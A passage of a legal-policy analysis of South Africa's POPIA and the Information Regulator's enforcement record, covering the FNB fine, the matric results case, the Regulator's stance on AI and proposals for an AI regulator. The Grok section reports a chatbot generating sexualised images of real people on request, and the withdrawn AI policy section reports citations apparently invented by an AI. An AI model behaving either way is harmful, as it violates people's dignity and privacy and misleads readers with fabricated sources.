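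The legal scholar Victoria Bronstein made the opposite criticism in 2022, arguing that the Act favours command over collaboration. The Act does let the Regulator conciliate and settle complaints. But it also treats every assessment report as an enforcement notice, which supports Bronstein's point, because an organisation that might have welcomed advice receives something close to an order. Both critics could be right, since the Act relies heavily on orders but an organisation that obeys one pays no fine for what it did before.

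### First National Bank

The Regulator fined First National Bank (FNB), one of South Africa's four biggest banks, without first giving it time to remedy the violation. A customer discovered that the bank's app was showing other people's details and told the Regulator, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*. The details included names, identity numbers, contact details and account numbers. The app exposed 88 home loan applications to 696 other customers, according to TechCentral's *Regulator hits FNB with R1-million Popia fine* (2026).

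After an assessment, the Regulator announced two notices against FNB on 26 October 2026. In the enforcement notice, which covered the bank's security in general, the Regulator found fault with how FNB identified, classified and responded to repeated incidents, and how it managed retention of personal information. The infringement notice imposed a fine of R1 million, a tenth of the maximum.

That fine depends on only nine of the 88 applicants, the ones whose account numbers the app revealed. Section 105 makes it an offence to mishandle account numbers if four things are true:

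- the breach is serious or persistent;
- it is likely to cause substantial damage or distress;
- the organisation knew or ought to have known of the risk;
- it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The Regulator found that FNB ought to have known and did too little. It reasoned that the exposure could cause damage because someone could combine the exposed details with data from other leaks to build complete profiles of the customers. This worry is reasonable, but FNB could reply that an account number is of limited use to a thief. If FNB chose a trial, a court would have to decide.

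If the app had hidden the nine account numbers and shown everything else, the Regulator could have issued only the enforcement notice. Yet an identity number and a home loan application are surely at least as sensitive as an account number. Parliament singled out one kind of information for immediate punishment, which looks rather arbitrary now that so many other details can help a fraudster.

### The dispute over school-leaving results

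South African newspapers have long published the results of matric, the final school exams. The Department of Basic Education stopped this when POPIA took full effect in July 2021. A school-leaver, Anle Spies, went to court with others, including the campaign group AfriForum. In January 2022 the parties agreed on an order under which newspapers would print examination numbers and results, but no names. The Regulator, also a party, confirmed the order, according to the lawyers Swart and Keeves in *Leave to Appeal Refused, but Questions Remain*.

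The Regulator later assessed the practice on its own initiative and decided that it was unlawful after all. In November 2024 it ordered the department to stop publishing the results in newspapers, to get consent from future candidates or their guardians, and to change its numbering system. Schools allocate the numbers in sequence and pupils sit in that order in the exams, so a pupil who remembered the seating order could work out a classmate's marks from the newspaper.

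The department refused, and on 23 December the Regulator fined it R5 million. The Regulator also asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop publication, but the judge ruled that the matter was not urgent, and the results appeared in January 2025.

On 12 December 2025, a full bench of the High Court in Pretoria upheld the department's appeal against the enforcement notice and set aside both notices. Judge Omphemetse Mooki called the Regulator's theory "fanciful", according to Moonstone's *Matric results*, and held that information identifies a person only if someone can make the identification "without any particular diligence". The court also excused the department for serving its appeal six days late, which mattered because an appeal suspends an enforcement notice and the department had been fined for not complying with one.

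The court's decision is persuasive on the facts. The department had never received a complaint of harm, and the Regulator's assessment report did not explain how pupils would identify each other. That explanation appeared only in the court papers. If the Regulator serves a notice about an AI model, it will need to already have evidence of what the model does with people's information when it serves the notice.

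The court's legal test is harder to defend. The Act's test for de-identification covers any "reasonably foreseeable method", which is wider than whether a stranger could identify someone without effort. The department can match every number to a name. Swart and Keeves point out that European law would probably treat the numbers as pseudonymised data, meaning data with codes in place of names, which the GDPR still protects. They suggest that the court could have accepted the numbers as personal information and then found the publication justified in the public interest. That would have been a better way to reach the same result, because the department would still have had its other duties under the Act.

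The narrower test could matter a good deal for AI. A bank might replace its customers' names with codes, give the records to a model developer and argue that the developer had received no personal information. The ruling doesn't clearly go that far. It concerned a number and a set of marks, which reveal far less than years of card payments. But Michalsons already reads the judgment to mean that speculative identification is not enough to bring information under POPIA, and companies will probably rely on it.

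The Regulator applied for leave to appeal and maintained, in *The Regulator Files an Application to Appeal the Judgment* (Information Regulator, 2025), that the application suspended the ruling and made both of its notices enforceable again. That is debatable, because the department's own appeal would normally keep the enforcement notice suspended. The department planned to publish the next results on 13 January 2026 anyway, according to Mawson's *Education dept to defy InfoReg as court date looms* (2026).

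On 3 June 2026 the High Court refused the Regulator leave to appeal and ordered it to pay costs. Moyo (2026) reported in *Information Regulator flunks matric results appeal* that the court found no reasonable prospect that another court would disagree. According to AfriForum's *Matric results case* (2026), the Regulator then asked the Supreme Court of Appeal directly for leave, and AfriForum said it would oppose the application. The application still appears to be pending.

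### Workload and other orders

The Regulator received 1,220 reports of security breaches between April and the end of August 2026, about eight a day, according to *InfoReg concerned by ‘alarming’ rate of data breaches* (Mzekandaba, 2026). That brought the total so far to more than 8,000. Tshepo Boikanyo, the Regulator's head of POPIA enforcement, said some organisations don't report breaches, so the true number of breaches is higher. The Regulator also received over 3,800 complaints the year before, a tenth of them about direct marketing.

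The Regulator enforces the Act alongside its work on access to information. Its budget was R110.8 million in 2024/25, and it has been losing staff. It has invested in digital reporting and dashboards that track breaches (Malinga, 2026, *InfoReg strengthens cyber defences as breaches mount*). These help it see what organisations report, but people still have to investigate. Since the end of November 2026, it has had too few members to take formal decisions.

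Many of the Information Regulator's cases end with an order and no fine. In August 2026 the Regulator gave the South African Bureau of Standards 90 days to improve its security after a ransomware attack in 2024. The Regulator also ordered a public college to comply with the Act after an accidental internal leak, according to Bizcommunity's *Accidental data leaks are still PoPIA violations*. It issued an enforcement notice to the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem in 2023, and another to WhatsApp after publishing a legal analysis of WhatsApp's privacy policy in March 2021. Two direct marketing cases, against the insurer OUTsurance and the mobile operator MTN, were before the Enforcement Committee in August 2026.

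None of the Regulator's published actions appears to have concerned an automated decision or an AI system. The Regulator's *Media Statements* lists more than 90 statements and invitations from 2021 to June 2026, and none of their titles mentions either. The cases reported since then are about security and marketing.

The absence of section 71 cases is weak evidence that organisations comply with the section. Organisations must report data breaches but have no express duty to disclose automated refusals, so the Regulator would have to find these cases itself while receiving eight new breach reports a day.

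## What has the Regulator said about AI, and can POPIA do the work of an AI law?

The Regulator has issued no binding rule and no guidance note specifically about AI. Its known views come mainly from a planning document, a webinar and press interviews, all from 2026. Pansy Tlakula, who expressed most of them, left office on 30 November. POPIA can deal with AI that misuses people's information, but much of what an AI law would normally cover lies outside it.

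### Rules and guidance

The codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus come closest to binding rules on AI, because they deal with automated decisions. The Regulator's more recent rule-making has covered other subjects. In 2025 it issued draft regulations for healthcare data, according to LEX Africa's *Code Red to Code Regulated* (2026), and in May 2026 it was taking comments on a code for handling personal information at gated entrances.

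Guidance notes rank below codes. According to Michalsons' *Guidance note by information regulator*, they are advisory and bind nobody, not even the Regulator. In July 2026, the Regulator's list of guidance notes began with its *Guidance note on direct marketing*, from December 2024. The other notes on the list covered elections, special personal information, children and Covid-19.

The Information Regulator does not seem to be preparing a note on AI either. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan*, which runs from April 2026 to March 2027, sets no target for one, and none of the Regulator's media statements up to June 2026 announces a draft in its title.

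The plan lists among the Regulator's weaknesses a lack of clear policy positions on legitimate interests, the sale of personal information, CCTV, and whether foreign countries protect information adequately. Two of these matter a great deal for AI. Legitimate interests are the usual legal ground for training AI models, and adequacy affects anyone who pays to use a foreign model. A note on legitimate interests alone would probably help AI developers more than a general statement about AI.

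None of the Information Regulator's media statements since 2021 also has a title about ChatGPT or training models on people's posts, though officials may have discussed either in interviews. The Regulator's most closely related work is on WhatsApp's privacy policy.

### Grok

Around the start of 2026, news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing sexualised images of real people whenever users asked for them. Tlakula wrote in her foreword to the performance plan that Grok had "egregiously violated the rights to privacy and human dignity" of a number of people.

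The Regulator appears to have gone no further than criticism. None of its media statements up to June has Grok in the title. On 23 February, 61 data protection authorities signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), which asks developers to build in safeguards and to remove harmful images quickly. Six African authorities signed, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, but South Africa's did not.

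Other regulators used their powers. Britain's data protection authority, the ICO (2026), opened an investigation into X and Grok's developer, xAI. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada had started a case on 15 January, partly to establish whether the companies had valid consent to use people's information. It published the result in June as *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004* (2026).

South African campaigners don't seem to have turned to the Regulator either. In *Grok’s undress feature violates South Africans’ rights, and must be stopped now*, Bird writes that the media watchdog Moxii Africa sent letters of demand to X, three ministers, the film and publications board and the communications regulator, Icasa. Bird doesn't list the Information Regulator as a recipient. One possible reason is that criminal law deals with such images more directly. Bird cites the Cybercrimes Act, which prohibits disclosing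 intimate images without consent, as well as the Films and Publications Act and the law on sexual offences.

POPIA probably applies too. A fake picture of a recognisable woman is information about an identifiable person, and X would struggle to find a ground in section 11 for making it. It is less certain that section 3 reaches a foreign company like xAI, but the Regulator served an enforcement notice on WhatsApp despite a similar doubt. Criminal law mostly requires the police to find each person who made or shared an image. An enforcement notice could instead have ordered the company to stop Grok from producing such images. The Regulator could have opened an assessment on its own initiative, and the case would have been a good test of whether POPIA works against a generative model.

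### Plans to amend the Act

In the same foreword, Tlakula called for amendments to adapt POPIA to an era of "big data, AI, misinformation & disinformation, and data brokering". The plan contains no draft wording for them. The Regulator's members were due to approve the proposals by the end of June 2026, and the Regulator is due to send them to the justice minister between January and March 2027. This timetable has apparently slipped already, because the plan also gives 2025/26 as the expected year for the same submission.

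Tshepo Boikanyo, until now the Regulator's head of POPIA enforcement, becomes chief executive on 4 January 2027, according to *New InfoReg leadership as Tlakula’s term ends* (Mzekandaba, 2026). He will be in charge of the staff when the proposals go to the minister. The minister then has to accept them, and Parliament has to pass them.

Parliament could fix many of POPIA's weaknesses by amending it. For example, it could require organisations to tell people about automated decisions, or let the Regulator fine a company for a serious breach without first ordering it to stop.

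### The withdrawn AI policy

POPIA matters so much for AI partly because the government's attempt at a national AI policy failed. On 10 April 2026 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published an 86-page draft for comment. It covered topics from supercomputers to the digitisation of indigenous languages (Burger-Smidt, 2026, *Speak now or forever hold your peace*).

Two weeks later, News24 reported that some of the draft's sources did not exist. At least six of its 67 references were fictitious, and experts thought an AI system had probably invented them, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal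 of draft AI Policy* (2026). The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and a Government Gazette notice dated 12 June made it official. By then the department had suspended two officials while it investigated.

The draft would not have created enforceable duties. It described itself as a "point of departure" for later guidelines, sectoral approaches and regulatory requirements. Even if it had been adopted, companies would still have had to look to POPIA for what they could lawfully do with customers' data.

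The withdrawal mainly caused delay. The department at first hoped to send a new version to the Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to ITWeb (2026). By late October the Cabinet date had moved to March 2027, with public comment only after that, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, Whitehead (2026) reported that the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it, and that MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act. Even if MPs decide to write one, it is unlikely to be in force soon, given that POPIA took more than seven years to get from the President's signature to full enforcement.

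In the meantime, several other laws apply to particular uses of AI. The Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act applies to a landlord who rejects tenants because of their race, whether or not the landlord uses software, and the Employment Equity Act applies to employers. The Consumer Protection Act governs how companies sell to people. Financial regulators published a report on AI in 2025, and their joint cybersecurity standard took effect the same year, according to LEX Africa. Only the standard is binding on financial institutions.

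### Tlakula's case for POPIA

According to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026), Tlakula argued at a webinar in May 2026, a month after the withdrawal, that POPIA should remain the "legal backbone" of AI regulation and that rules written for AI should add to it rather than replace it. AI may make organisations more efficient and competitive, but it still has to comply with existing law.

Tlakula described POPIA and AI as "frenemies". Many AI systems rely on collecting large amounts of data and profiling people, while the Act requires organisations to collect no more than they need and to know why they are collecting it. She named risks including continuous monitoring, facial recognition, poor data, discriminatory results and decisions that nobody can explain. She also complained that new laws and policies tend to mention POPIA in general terms without building privacy into the systems they set up.

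She gave Mzekandaba (2026) an example of this in September, for *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*. A form for the registry that lets consumers opt out of direct marketing, she said, asks for their marital status and gender. To stop unwanted calls, the registry hardly needs to know whether someone is married.

Her colleague Boikanyo told the same reporter that AI models often keep personal information for longer than its purpose allows, which POPIA forbids. "With AI models, we don't know what then happens with this personal information," he said. Finding out is technically difficult, but the Regulator can start an assessment, demand a developer's records and ask what tests the developer has run to see whether its model repeats personal details.

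Mukelani Dimba, who heads education and communication at the Regulator, said that developers treat data protection as an afterthought. They invite the Regulator into sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology, only when they are about to expand. Dimba considers this "too late" and wants thorough audits of who is developing AI for the South African market, where they are doing it, and how their systems use personal information. This is a sensible proposal, and POPIA already gives the Regulator the power to carry out such assessments. The Regulator can also scrutinise government projects by examining proposed laws and policies that affect personal information. It plans nine reports on such proposals in 2026/27, up from six the year before.

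Tlakula added that South Africa has no national AI policy, "so it's a free for all". That is hard to reconcile with what she said in May. If POPIA is the backbone of AI regulation, then a company that trains a model on private messages without a lawful ground is breaking the law, whether or not the communications department has published a policy. Her narrower point, that organisations write their own internal AI policies if they have any, is fair. But the Regulator could address this itself by publishing guidance, which needs neither a new Act nor Cabinet approval.

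### What POPIA leaves out

POPIA has advantages as a substitute for an AI law. It binds both companies and government departments, it does not depend on any particular technology, and the Regulator already exists to enforce it. An AI Act would take years to put all of that in place. How much POPIA can do depends on the kind of harm.

| Situation | What POPIA covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
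| A clinic's chatbot reveals a patient's diagnosis | The security failure, and the duty to report it | Whether the chatbot's medical advice is safe |
| A manager rejects a job applicant after weighing an AI score | The accuracy of her information, and her access to it | Any right to challenge the use of the score under section 71 |
| An AI agent books the wrong flight | What the agent does with the traveller's details | Who pays for the ticket |
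| A model helps someone write malware | Nothing, unless personal information is involved | Testing before release, and any duty to refuse |

The last row shows the widest gap. POPIA applies only to personal information, and an AI system can do serious damage without using any. For example, Tlakula cited the withdrawn policy's invented sources at the webinar as a case of AI risk. POPIA could not have prevented that mistake, because a journal article that does not exist is not personal information, except perhaps where it carries a real academic's name.

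POPIA also does not require anyone to test how a model behaves before releasing it. Its rules on security and prior approval cover only what happens to people's data. A developer could comply with them without checking whether its model will produce instructions for attacking a power station.

Section 71 does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part. These probably include many important decisions, since employers and hospitals often use AI to advise staff. A job applicant can still ask the employer to correct a mistake in her record. But if the record is accurate and the AI's score predicts job performance poorly, POPIA offers her little help.

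AI agents carry out tasks such as booking travel or paying invoices with little supervision. Under POPIA, the responsible party is meant to decide how to use information, but an agent given a broad instruction may choose which files to open and which companies to send them to. The organisation that set the agent to work should still be responsible, as it is for a chatbot. The duty to define a specific purpose is harder to meet, because people use agents to avoid spelling out each step.

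If the agent spends money badly, a different statute applies, the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002. Section 20, which Parliament wrote for much simpler programs, presumes that a person who uses an "electronic agent" to make a contract is bound by the contract's terms, even if that person never reviewed what the agent did.

POPIA could also cover less if the courts keep the narrow test of what identifies a person that the High Court used in the dispute over school-leaving results. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and one of the Regulator's first five members, believes that an examination number is personal information and that the judges may have been wrong.

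### Who should regulate AI?

Snail ka Mtuze called POPIA "a great piece of legislation" at a conference in November, according to Tredger (2026), in *SA’s data legislation advancing but gaps remain*. But he does not want the Information Regulator to become the AI regulator as well. He prefers an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator whenever a case involves personal information, as reported by Mzekandaba (2026), in *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*.

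His main reason is that AI is developing quickly and a new institution takes a long time to build. He wants the President to create the institute by proclamation now, with legislation to follow, so that an organisation already exists when the policy arrives. The Regulator's own history supports his point. In a tribute to Tlakula, Snail ka Mtuze recalled that the Regulator had no office, staff or budget when her term began in December 2016. It started with five people in a borrowed office at the Department of Justice and now has more than 84 staff.

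Tlakula's reasons favour keeping data protection central. She regards it as a matter of human dignity, not information technology, and denies that privacy hinders innovation. A body created to promote or supervise AI might well treat personal information as one technical issue among many.

The two positions are closer than they look. Tlakula argued that POPIA should be the backbone of AI regulation, which doesn't require the Regulator to do all of it, and she accepted that AI needs some rules of its own. Snail ka Mtuze would leave data cases with the Regulator, or at least involve it in them. They differ mostly in emphasis and on whether the country should set up a second body before it has a law for it to enforce.

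Judging by the Regulator's performance plan, Snail ka Mtuze is right that it should not take on AI as a whole. It already enforces two Acts. In the plan, the Regulator admits that it lacks the capacity to keep up with new technology, especially AI, and it expects to finish only half of its complex POPIA complaints on time in 2026/27, down from an estimated 60% the year before. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires different skills from investigating a data breach, and the Regulator already loses many of its trained staff to better-paid private jobs. But a new institute would have to compete for the same people, probably on a similar government budget.

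A second body would also create boundary disputes. Snail ka Mtuze himself mentioned the overlap between POPIA, the Regulator's guidance on direct marketing and the work of the National Consumer Commission. AI would create many more such overlaps, because most commercial systems use some personal information. A lender whose model wrongly rejects people could have to answer to both bodies, or to neither if each expects the other to act. Any law that creates the institute should therefore specify which body leads.

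His proposal to start by proclamation is also limited because only an Act of Parliament could give an office the power to fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. The President could probably still set up an office by proclamation and give it staff to study and test AI systems, which would be useful.
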